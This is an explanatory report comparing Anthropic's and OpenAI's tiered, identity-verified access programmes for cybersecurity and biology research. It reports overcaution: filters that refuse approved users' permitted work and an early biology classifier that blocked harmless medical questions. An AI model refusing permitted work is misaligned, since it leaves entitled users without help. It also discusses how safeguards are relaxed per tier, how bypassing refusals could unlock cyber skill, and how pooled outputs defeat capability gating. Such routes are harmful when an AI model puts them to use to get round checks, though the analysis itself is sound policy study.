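Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. Its target for Red Team Access is two weeks, but it says high demand is slowing reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access, where it reviews each organisation in depth with the US government. Applicants for the two upper tiers who qualify for a lower one get that access while they wait, so a penetration tester whose review is delayed can still analyse malware.

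OpenAI publishes no target time for processing applications. It says only that verification itself may be quick and that the rest of the wait depends on its wider review and on setting up access.

### Refusing defenders and admitting impostors

Any check will approve some impostors and refuse some defenders, and when most applicants are honest, even a good check can refuse more defenders than impostors. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are impostors. A check that stops 90% of impostors and wrongly refuses 5% of defenders turns away 90 impostors and 495 defenders. It cuts the share of impostors from one in 100 applicants to about one in 940 approved users, but about 85% of the people it refuses are honest.

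The real numbers could be much better or worse. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many people apply to its cyber programme, how many it refuses, or how often refused applicants succeed on a later attempt. OpenAI's April plan to admit thousands of individuals indicates scale but not error rates.

Some honest applicants fail because they lack the right document. Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse scans, digital identity cards and temporary paper documents. Anthropic accepts documents from most countries, and OpenAI accepts them from a list of supported countries and territories. OpenAI also accepts residence permits and employment authorisation cards, which helps people who live outside their country of citizenship. Someone without an accepted document may have no other way to get access, since OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* rules out exceptions.

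Some applicants have valid documents and still fail. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company said he had passed Persona's check several times, but each time got a message that he might be ineligible. He said Anthropic had verified him instantly. A teammate got into OpenAI's programme after a few tries on different devices. The researcher suspected the cause was an earlier application he had made by mistake through the organisation route.

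OpenAI's limit of one account per person could have the same effect. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had held access since April wrote that his work email address couldn't meet the new account-security rule. At the suggestion of OpenAI's support staff, he opened a new account with a personal address, passed Persona's check and was then told he might be ineligible. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the cause in either case, but a rule that stops impostors from reusing one passport could easily block an honest person who has to change accounts.

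People who get in without trouble rarely post about it, so these threads show that such failures happen but can't show how common they are.

A liveness test makes it harder to use a stolen passport, but an impostor can pay a passport's owner to take the selfie. A criminal can also apply under his own name if he has no record that the check would find. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that its measures won't prevent all misuse and that they work together with its other safeguards.

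OpenAI has tightened its checks over time. When it introduced identity checks for organisations in April 2025, Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* reported that one document could verify one organisation every 90 days. The current limit, one account or organisation per document, is stated without a time period. The cyber programme at first relied on automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes later tiers for users who were also willing to prove that they were defenders. This was a sensible change, because an identity document doesn't show what someone does for a living.

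### The Daybreak Blue verification error

In August 2026, OpenAI removed some individual users' access to Daybreak Blue. It said it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process that affected their accounts. "This was our error, and we're sorry for the disruption," it wrote. It asked those users to verify again but warned that reapplying might not restore their access.

Verifying again did not restore access for at least one user. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), he wrote that he had held Daybreak Blue for more than a month before losing it. When he verified again, OpenAI found him ineligible, and support staff told him they could neither restore the earlier result nor change the new one. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* cites a TechCrunch report that five researchers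 had lost access. It adds that OpenAI paused model training the same week, but that the two events don't appear to be connected.

OpenAI didn't say in its notice what the fault was or how many accounts it affected. The wording suggests that OpenAI may have approved people without checking them properly. If so, asking them to verify again was reasonable. If the earlier approvals were sound, OpenAI could have restored them. Either way, it reviewed the new applications under its current rules, so someone it had approved under older rules could lose access without having done anything wrong.

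### Reapplying and appealing

A refused applicant has more options at Anthropic. The company allows a second attempt after seven days, and someone who fails the identity check itself can also contact it through a help form. People who believe they were wrongly banned can use an appeal form, and Anthropic can look at the records Persona holds when it reviews an appeal. It doesn't describe a formal appeal against a refusal by the Cyber Verification Program. It also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that breaks its policies.

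OpenAI lets an applicant try again only when the verification process allows it, and its support staff can't overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it. This is an improvement on what the researcher in the forum thread was told, which was that the programme supported no retries or appeals. But a person refused without a reason doesn't know what to fix, so in practice they are little better off than an organisation that Anthropic never invited to Glasswing.

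Using an outside firm can also leave applicants unsure who is supposed to help them. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a 2025 thread about OpenAI's earlier identity checks, an applicant reported that Persona had referred him back to OpenAI, whose support staff hadn't answered for days.

OpenAI has a reason to keep the details of its checks secret, since explaining them could help an impostor do better next time. It could still have a person review contested cases. If most of the people refused are honest, as in the example of 10,000 applicants, even a slow review would help many defenders.

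### Privacy and accountability

Applicants have to hand over personal data to get access. According to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*, Persona collects templates of facial geometry, which count as biometric data. If these are stolen, a person can't change their face the way they would change a password. Because OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona, a breach there could also reveal who has permissive access at either company, and criminals would value that list.

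Persona holds the documents and selfies, and Anthropic says it doesn't copy them or use them to train its models. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* allowed Persona to use the data to improve its fraud prevention. The current version allows its use only to provide and support verification and fraud prevention, but refers to "fraud prevention partners" in the plural. Neither version specifies how long Persona keeps the images. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* also notes this gap and adds that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about the concentration of sensitive identity data with vendors.

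An identity check lets the developer hold a known person responsible. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicts that it will help Anthropic track users' activity and deter some hacking. The check also makes a ban harder to evade, because a banned user who could otherwise return the same day with a new email address now needs another person's document and probably that person's face.

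Identity checks work best against people who would have to use their own names, such as a security employee tempted to try an exploit on a competitor. They work much less well against a criminal group that can pay strangers to verify accounts, but they still raise the group's costs because it has to find a new stranger after each ban.

That is probably enough to justify asking for a passport before giving someone access to a model that writes working exploits, especially as people who refuse can still use the general models for ordinary security work. The case would be stronger if Anthropic published how long Persona keeps the images. A reviewer may need them for an appeal, but that only justifies keeping them until the time for appealing has passed.

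## Matching safeguards to tiers of users

A developer can learn who a user is and what they do for a living from a passport and a testing certificate, but it still has to decide which requests to allow from that user's account. To decide, it lists the tasks in security work, ranks them by how much harm they could do and how much defenders need them, and chooses which safeguards to lift for which users.

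### From tasks to permissions

In June, OpenAI sorted its customers' security work into three groups. Secure development covers scanning, reviewing and patching code. Defensive operations cover hunting for intruders, writing rules that detect attacks, deciding which flaws to fix first and checking that patches work. Authorised offensive testing covers penetration testing, red teaming, and developing or validating exploits. Malware analysis appears under both defensive operations and offensive testing, which is reasonable because taking malware apart also teaches people how to build it.

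Some uses are easy to rank. Almost every software team needs code review, and blocking it would hurt far more defenders than attackers, so both companies allow it without an application. Few people have a legitimate need to break into a live system, and a wrong approval there could do much more harm, so that work belongs in the upper tiers. Ransomware has no real defensive use. According to Cycode, a security vendor that joined Anthropic's earlier single-level programme, Anthropic kept ransomware writing and bulk data theft blocked for everyone but let vetted users do risky work with a clear defensive purpose.

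Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a stricter ranking that sorts whole AI systems instead of tasks. They want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to define the tiers. They assess each system's capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its purpose and safety record. The highest result decides the tier, so a harmless stated purpose can't lower a powerful system's tier. Their autonomy scale runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or change its own deployment. The companies' tier tables don't measure autonomy. They list penetration testing as a task whether a person approves each step or an AI agent works alone.

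The final step depends on which safeguards the developer can lift separately. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) explained that Daybreak Blue removed the filters on GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's main general model, but left its trained refusals in place.

In OpenAI's internal test of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits and bypassing logins, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and offered only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with a request to write a Mac program that gets round the system's password store and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome, which can let a thief into someone's accounts. Because OpenAI filled the test with difficult requests, the results don't show how much Blue helps with everyday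 work such as investigating a break-in.

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI now has three levels of access and requires a further approval for its strongest cyber model.

| Access | Tasks | Who may apply | Main models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Threat modelling, secure code review, patching, general network defence | No application needed | General models with standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Vulnerability triage, secure code review, malware analysis, detection engineering, incident response, patch validation | Individuals aged 18 or over, companies, governments | Reduced refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna; usually standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models; always standard safeguards on the GPT-6.2 models |
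| Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Business and enterprise organisations | Reduced refusals on all the general models above and on GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber approval | Finding flaws, testing how attackers could exploit them, developing fixes | Red organisations, with separate approval | GPT-6 Cyber with reduced refusals |

The Blue row includes the word "usually" because employees with Blue access can also get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models if their company has Red approval. An independent researcher with Blue access can't get them this way, however good her record.

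### Why Blue leaves GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards on

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to measure the risks of its models. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports an internal test on flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine, V8. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol, the lighter model for everyday work, reached 50.5% and is also rated Critical.

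The flaws in that test had become public between June and August 2026. Attackers often exploit a flaw after it becomes public and before everyone has installed the patch, so a model that turns half of such flaws into working attacks could shorten the time defenders have. In early tests, the GPT-6.2 models were also easier to prompt into breaking their rules than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI adjusted their refusals.

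In an outside evaluation by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, but no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

OpenAI responded to the test results by tightening the default restrictions on high-risk requests, and Blue leaves those defaults in place. The help page doesn't explain why, but judging by the models' ratings, OpenAI seems to want an approved organisation behind anyone who uses a Critical model with fewer safeguards. Individuals can't get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra or either GPT-6.2 model, all of which are above the Critical threshold. Blue does loosen restrictions on GPT-5.6 Sol, which fell below it.

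OpenAI's original plan for GPT-6 Astra, described in September, was to give a group of testers the model's advanced cyber abilities first and then extend access through Blue. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Blue users would get access once the company was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". By November, only Blue users at organisations with Red approval had received it.

OpenAI admits that the new defaults hinder some legitimate vulnerability research, and that the GPT-6.2 models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for the security work they do allow. A Blue user may therefore do better with an older model such as GPT-6 Sol, where Blue approval has some effect. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some researchers complain Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

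### Anthropic's tiers

Anthropic includes the same models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, in all three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program and varies only the cyber safeguards.

| Tier | Tasks | Who may apply | Plans | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, detection engineering, vulnerability triage and validation | Organisations and individuals | Pro, Max, Ultra, Team, Enterprise, API | No default limit for organisations; individual access covers one person |
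| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, imitating known attackers, developing offensive tools and exploits | Organisations | Enterprise, API | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Enterprise, API | Up to 25 |

The user limits are strict. In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator of the organisation counts towards the limit, and if the total exceeds it, all of the organisation's workspaces lose access until enough users are removed. In the two upper tiers, a company can add only members of the team it named in its application. The limits mean fewer logins to guard and make little difference to a firm with six testers, but a bank with 90 would have to leave some out.

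A company can hold more than one tier of access and divide its staff between them. Anthropic recommends Defense Access for most of the security team, Red Team Access for the company's testers, and Specialized Access only for the few people whose work is still blocked under Red Team Access.

Access can depend on an organisation's customers as well as its tasks. In its October guidance, Anthropic said it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because those customers are more likely to put the capabilities to another use. Two firms doing identical penetration tests could therefore get different decisions on access.

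### Activities prohibited in every tier

Anthropic's published list isn't exhaustive, but it names six things that no tier permits:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working
- physical damage
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with a stated malicious intent

Several of these also restrict honest testers. A power company might want to know whether an intruder could damage a transformer. Under Specialized Access, its team can look for a route to the controls, but it can't ask Claude to help cause the damage.

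OpenAI's main prohibition depends on permission rather than effect. Its cyber abuse policy forbids compromising a system's integrity, confidentiality or availability with malicious intent, without authorisation, or beyond what the owner has authorised. Under that wording, overloading a server could be legitimate if the owner has asked for a stress test. In practice, the policy may differ less from a ban based on effect, because OpenAI also says that some safeguards can still apply at the Red tier.

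Approval for security work doesn't carry over to other fields. An Anthropic customer with Specialized Access meets the same biology safeguards as anyone else.

### How Glasswing members move into Specialized Access

Members of Project Glasswing don't have to apply again. Their access to the models they already used continues under the old terms, and Anthropic is moving them into Specialized Access for newer models, starting with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The exemption from reapproval covers "current models", so Anthropic could still ask for a review when it releases a stronger one.

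Glasswing members are a poor fit for Specialized Access. Anthropic chose them for their reach and gave them Mythos for defensive work, whereas Specialized Access is for teams that attack critical systems with permission. Anthropic says running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify an organisation, and it recommends Defense Access for most infrastructure operators. A water company that joined Glasswing in June therefore moves into the top tier, while a similar company that applies today would probably get the bottom one.

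Newcomers still get the same Mythos models, with more safeguards. Anthropic has good reason not to take permissions away from partners in the middle of their work. But the case for letting those partners keep the top tier weakens as new applicants have to prove they need it.

### Following one exploit through the tiers

Suppose the maker of a hospital's file-transfer server has just announced a flaw in it. Installing the patch means shutting the server down for a night, and someone has already published a program that exploits the flaw. The hospital's security analyst wants to know whether the program works against the server as the hospital has configured it, so she builds a copy of the server in a lab and asks an AI model to help her test the program there.

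With OpenAI's standard access, she can get help reading the announcement, checking the server's version and planning the patch, but probably not with the exploit. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that, at launch, the model allowed defensive tasks such as secure code review and blocked exploit creation.

Blue is less predictable. The analyst wants to triage vulnerabilities, which Blue covers, but she does it by validating exploits, which OpenAI listed under Red in August. GPT-5.5 with trusted access did similar work in OpenAI's May examples, so she has a fair chance with an older model if the exploit is simple. Her Blue approval makes no difference if she selects GPT-6.2 Astra.

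The Red tier's stated purpose includes exploit validation, but the hospital would have to apply for access. Once it has Red, she can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, or GPT-6.2 Astra with reduced refusals, to adapt the published program to her copy of the server.

Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber would give her a model that is more likely to succeed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that it scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a specified flaw in a remote target, while GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1%. In a version of the test with a tempting service outside the permitted scope, GPT-6 Cyber left that service alone in 99.93% of runs, and in every run when it had safety instructions. These are OpenAI's own tests, but staying within scope matters to a hospital because its other servers may be on the same network.

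The safeguards on Anthropic's public models may interrupt this kind of work. Defense Access should be enough, because it includes validating vulnerabilities, and the analyst could apply as an individual if she were doing independent research. If no exploit existed and she had to write one, she would need Red Team Access, which covers exploit development. The boundary between validation and development is hard to place. Changing two lines of a published program to suit the hospital's settings is validation, while rewriting most of it looks more like development.

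Red Team Access would also let the hospital's own testers try the exploit on the live server, with permission. Specialized Access adds nothing for this task, but it would matter if the target were the control system of a power grid.

### Separate models or adjustable safeguards

OpenAI ties its tiers largely to models. On Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, customers get Blue by selecting a version of GPT-5.6 Sol and Red by selecting GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* gives the tier its own model name, which points to GPT-5.6-Cyber by default. But OpenAI also varies the safeguards on general models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

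With a separate model, the developer can more easily train it for offensive work, measure its risks before release, limit it to a few customers and retire it. OpenAI, for example, will retire GPT-5.5-Cyber from its developer service on 1 February 2027. Someone who steals a Blue login can't reach any of the specialised models, however they word their requests.

That protection is probably smaller than it looks. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI sells to the public with standard safeguards. Android Central reports a score of 42.4% for Astra on ExploitGym, about six points below GPT-6 Cyber's. If OpenAI tested both models the same way, someone who got past Astra's refusals would have access to most of GPT-6 Cyber's skill at this task.

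Separate models also make more work for users, because the specialised one isn't always better. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to shorter, less detailed reports. Sol with Blue access also did best on a harder exploit test at its standard length. A team with Red access may have to switch models between finding a flaw and writing it up. OpenAI must also decide what Blue users may do with each new general model, and if it is cautious, those users stay on older models.

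Anthropic's design avoids that delay. An independent researcher with Defense Access uses the same model, Mythos 5.2, as a team with Specialized Access, so a team that moves up a tier doesn't have to rebuild the prompts and tools it has tuned to that model.

Anthropic's safeguards have to apply the tiers to each request, which includes distinguishing between validating an exploit and developing one. If they are too loose, a Defense user gets help meant for vetted red teams. Safeguards that are too strict stop approved users from doing permitted work, which Anthropic warns still happens. An analyst who is refused may not know whether her request was above her tier or the filter made a mistake. A stolen Defense login is also more dangerous than a stolen Blue one, because it gives direct access to a Mythos model.

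Toh and Jain would be stricter than Anthropic and OpenAI. They would reserve frontier systems for vetted organisations and purposes, which would rule out giving most individual researchers access to Mythos or selling GPT-6.2 Astra to the general public. Both companies rely on safeguards to move powerful systems to a lower tier, but in Toh and Jain's scheme good safeguards can only ease the conditions of access within a tier.

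### Access control inside one set of weights

A developer could also vary how much of a single model each user's requests can draw on. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, tested this on two small open-weight models, each with 1.7 billion parameters. They wanted a single model to lose its knowledge of a dangerous subject for some users and keep it for others.

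In the first model, Qwen3-1.7B, the method works on 84 large matrices (grids of numbers). It approximates each one as the product of two others, W ≈ BA, whose components have a fixed order. Keeping only the first *r* components reduces the capacity of that part of the model. Each matrix has ten possible settings, so there are 10<sup>84</sup> combinations.

A user's profile consists of one setting for each matrix. The service links the profile to the user's identity and applies it while the model generates an answer. The researchers first trained the model to work with reduced settings, then searched for profiles that lowered its score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics towards 25%, the score expected from guessing among four answers. A profile also had to preserve the model's other knowledge and its fluency. They measured fluency by perplexity, which rises as a model gets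 worse at predicting ordinary text, and allowed it to rise by at most 10%.

They searched using half of the questions and kept the other half for a single final test. The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B in percentage points.

| Subject of the profile | Fall in score on the search questions | Fall in score on the new questions | Fall needed to reach guessing on the new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
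| Biology | 7.5 | 3.8 | 40.1 |
| Chemistry | 16.0 | 5.3 | 22.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.4 | −1.0 (the score rose) | 16.6 |

On new questions, the biology profile lowered the score by about a tenth of the necessary amount and the chemistry profile by about a quarter. The cyber profile did not lower the score, and it raised perplexity by 12%, which is over the limit. The search found no cyber profile within the limit on either model. On the second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the chemistry profile also failed, raising the score on new questions.

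The weak cyber result may partly reflect Qwen3-1.7B's limited cyber knowledge. With no restrictions, the model answered 43.2% of the cyber questions correctly, compared with 67.6% in biology. When the researchers looked only at questions it had answered correctly, cyber knowledge was about as easy to suppress as biology, though chemistry remained easier. A larger model might respond differently, but a multiple-choice test would still be weak evidence of whether it could write an exploit.

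Some users need several restrictions at once. Vanagas and colleagues combined profiles by taking the lower setting for each matrix. Combining them made the restrictions slightly stronger on average but could sharply reduce the model's general usefulness. On SmolLM2, no single profile changed the score in unrelated subjects by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by about 17 points.

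A developer can't approve each restriction separately and assume that the combination will be usable. Suppose a model scores the right answer 10 points above the best wrong one, and each of two restrictions reduces that lead by 6. Under either restriction alone, the right answer still leads by 4 points, but under both it trails by 2 and the model gets the question wrong.

The method assumes that users can only send questions and read answers. Someone who can retrain the weights can undo it. Its security results are also averages over test questions, so they don't rule out a prompt that recovers the knowledge.

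The guarantees weaken further when users pool their outputs. If two people can pass questions to each other, they do at least as well in every subject as whichever of them has better access. To guarantee that the pair can't answer dangerous questions, the developer has to test the combination that takes the higher setting for each matrix. When their profiles restrict different matrices, this combination is the full model, as was true of three of the four such combinations in the main experiment on Qwen3-1.7B. The method can't rule out that two restricted users could recreate the full model by comparing answers, though the proof doesn't show that they can.

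Pooling is also a problem for the commercial tiers. A tester with Red Team Access can email a working exploit to a friend who has no approval, and no setting on the friend's account would prevent it.

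## Access to models for biology

Anthropic and OpenAI run separate programmes for biologists and security researchers. Security researchers can apply to either company as individuals. In biology, OpenAI accepts only organisations and university laboratories, and Anthropic hasn't said clearly whether it accepts individuals.

### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic's public model, Fable, discusses basic biology and medicine but passes professional research questions to a model from the weaker Opus line. These include questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide for life-science companies by the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

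The classifier behind these blocks used to be much broader. Anthropic said that starting with a broad classifier let it release Fable 5 weeks or months sooner than if it had waited for a precise one. It later rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that blocks on harmless elementary and medical questions then fell by 85%, but the classifier still applied to professional research.

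The Life Sciences Verification Program (LSVP) gives approved researchers a Mythos model with biology safeguards designed for professional research and development. Anthropic says that "all other safeguards remain in place", so the usual cyber filters should still apply if a biologist asks for a software exploit. Some biology filtering also remains. IntuitionLabs reports that Mythos 5.1 runs classifiers for the same categories of risk as Fable, with a different threshold for approved users. Anthropic hasn't published a list of the biological tasks the LSVP permits.

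In September 2026 the programme was an invite-only beta. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, and only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Since the release of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic has invited life sciences researchers to apply, but its page about the model doesn't say what applicants must show. The page describes Mythos users as "vetted organizations". The September announcement also mentioned vetted individuals, but didn't say which programme would accept them.

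Anthropic gives security teams a detailed list of the certificates and registers it accepts, but biologists have no such list. IntuitionLabs found no detailed criteria in September and links their absence to the danger that publications about AI and biological threats could themselves help an attacker. That danger is a good reason to keep some test results secret, but a list of accepted credentials would reveal very little biology.

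Researchers outside the programme may be missing useful help. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to chosen targets, a common first step towards a medicine, and sent the designs to two outside organisations for testing. Nearly half worked, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic calls typical. On a related test in Anthropic's later results, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. The safeguards may therefore matter more than the choice of model for this task, but the test doesn't show how Opus performs with the safeguards that ordinary users have.

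### OpenAI's programmes for biologists

For biological work, OpenAI offers a specialised family of models, GPT-Rosalind, and a separate route to its general models. GPT-Rosalind's first customers at its launch in April included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Customers approved by OpenAI can use the models in ChatGPT, in its coding tool Codex and through its developer service.

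The two main routes compare as follows, based on OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* and OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

| | GPT-Rosalind | Trusted Access for Biology Research |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations with Enterprise or Business agreements; laboratories at US universities through a separate Academic Plan | Organisations |
| What they must show | The organisation's identity, its research and how it intends to use the model | The applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply; a research purpose that fits the institution's mission |
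| Biology safeguards | Different safeguards for each of two tiers | Access for approved biology work; no public list of relaxed safeguards |
| Cyber safeguards | No relaxation announced | No relaxation announced; the terms allow only approved biology work |

GPT-Rosalind's lower tier, Discovery, covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Discovery users get an older model and stricter monitoring. The Research tier, for frontier biology, includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. A Discovery customer needs another review to move to the Research tier.

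*Request access*, OpenAI's application page for the GPT-Rosalind research preview, requires applicants to have a research purpose with clear public benefit, strong oversight and tight control over who uses the model. The person applying must also pass a government ID check. Under the terms for biology research on general models, the organisation confirms on the form which controls on insiders it has, such as channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of staff access and a named person responsible for insider threats. It must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects unauthorised access or misuse.

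OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes an older route that gives selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocks help with weapons. A biodefence programme also supports teams building applications such as early-warning systems and diagnostics. R&D World reports that the programme has separate tracks for developers and governments, and that OpenAI pays for the first group of developers to use GPT-Rosalind.

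### Differences between cyber and biology

Software makers can repair the flaws a model finds and send the fix to every user, but biology rarely has an equivalent. If a scientist discovers how a pathogen could become more dangerous, a vaccine or drug might help, but it usually takes much longer to develop, test and distribute than a software patch, and some people will never receive it. Early access to models can still help researchers prepare treatments, but finding more weaknesses alone may not make the public safer.

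Security researchers can publish the details of a software flaw once most users have installed the patch, but a dangerous biological finding may never be safe to publish. Yet most scientific journals and many funders require researchers to share data and tools openly, according to *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit.

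Nobody can authorise exposing the public to a pathogen in the way that the owner of a computer system can authorise an attack on it. Oversight comes instead from the researcher's institution. According to the University of Vermont, US National Institutes of Health guidelines require an institution to have a biosafety committee with authority to approve work on recombinant or synthetic genetic material. A purely computational project may not need that approval. Guidance from UMBC, a university in Maryland, encourages but does not require institutions to assess computational and AI research for biosecurity risks.

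Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that keyword filters and output screening suit biology badly because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new biological design will do. Researchers can run a purported software exploit in a lab within minutes, but they usually have to make a new protein to learn what it does. Feldman and colleagues therefore propose adding know-your-customer checks to the existing filters, with research institutions and the companies that host models sharing responsibility.

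Biology has a second point of control because it requires physical materials. Unlike a software exploit, which can do harm as soon as someone runs it, a biological design does nothing until someone builds it. Companies that make DNA to order can check both the order and the customer. According to IntuitionLabs, members of an industry consortium founded in 2009 compare every double-stranded gene order with a database of regulated pathogens. Carter and Butchello report that when an order resembles a pathogen or toxin, companies often ask for proof that the customer's institution is legitimate and for signed approval from its biosafety officer.

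An AI developer can't leave everything to these companies, because AI tools might help someone disguise a dangerous order. Carter and Butchello describe a study that tested this weakness. The researchers judged some of the resulting data and tools risky enough to put behind tiered access. Screening works like ordinary software, though, so its makers can update it when researchers find a gap.

### A framework for managed access

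Carter and Butchello based their framework on six case studies, interviews with 15 other people and a workshop. The framework assigns risk levels to specialised tools trained on biological data, such as those that predict a protein's structure. A tool gets a higher risk level if it could help someone misuse biology, particularly if it was also trained on new laboratory data, produces designs unlike anything in nature or works across many organisms.

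The required checks depend on the risk level and on what the user receives. Someone who downloads the whole model can remove its safeguards and pass it on, so downloading requires more evidence than using the same model through a hosted service.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the model | Who may use it through a hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
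| 2 (low) | General protein or genome model without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Designs variants of one virus commonly used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Learned from high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data to validate it | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

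To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user must pass an automatic email or phone number check and show a link to a relevant institution or group. A user who needs a reason for access must also pass a stricter identity check, such as a video call or a government document, and show some connection to the scientific community, such as publications or conference appearances. For a specific project, the reviewer looks at plans and evidence such as a grant, or contacts a colleague who knows about the work.

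Someone without a specific approved project can therefore use even the riskiest tool through a hosted service. OpenAI is stricter with its general models, which approved organisations may use only for the biology work described in their applications. The comparison isn't exact, because Carter and Butchello were writing about specialised tools. A general model that can plan experiments, write code and operate other tools may help with more steps of a harmful project, which could justify a stricter rule.

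### A university laboratory and an independent researcher

Suppose two biologists want to use AI to study the same family of proteins. One leads a laboratory at an American university, and the other left a similar job and now works alone.

| Scheme | University laboratory | Independent researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's LSVP | Can apply, but there is no public list of evidence to prepare | Invitation to apply mentions researchers, but access is for vetted organisations |
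| GPT-Rosalind | The laboratory's leader applies through the Academic Plan, or the university applies under its Enterprise agreement | No route for individuals |
| OpenAI's general models for biology | Someone with authority to represent the institution applies | No route for individuals |
| Carter and Butchello's level 4, through a hosted service | Institutional email address, firm identity check, publications or similar evidence | Same identity check; may show membership of a relevant group or offer a reasonable explanation |

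A laboratory can't use another laboratory's approval just because its researchers have university email addresses. The Academic Plan also doesn't let researchers connect GPT-Rosalind to their own software through OpenAI's developer service.

The independent researcher could form a company and apply as an organisation. But OpenAI's form for general models mentions controls such as dividing sensitive duties between staff, which a one-person company can't do. She can't use a former colleague's login either, because OpenAI limits Rosalind approvals to internal work by authorised personnel and forbids sharing credentials.

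She has more options with Anthropic's weaker models. Anthropic reserves its free and discounted team seats for laboratory leaders at academic or non-profit institutions, but any researcher can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. In biology and chemistry, those credits pay for Opus-class models with their normal safeguards.

### Affiliation as a substitute for trustworthiness

Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy often favour people at established, well-funded institutions over those at newer and poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South. The independent biologist has the same training and purpose as her former colleague, so their access differs mainly because of who employs them.

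Supporters of an affiliation test can reply that an employer such as a university can supervise a researcher, investigate a complaint and stop a project, which an AI company can't easily do from outside. This is also a reason for Feldman and colleagues' proposal to share responsibility with institutions. OpenAI says its requirements help it distinguish "credible, well-governed life-sciences users" from people with no scientific need. Biologists are also familiar with the basic check, and many of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed thought that confirming an email address and affiliation could reduce risk without burdening users much.

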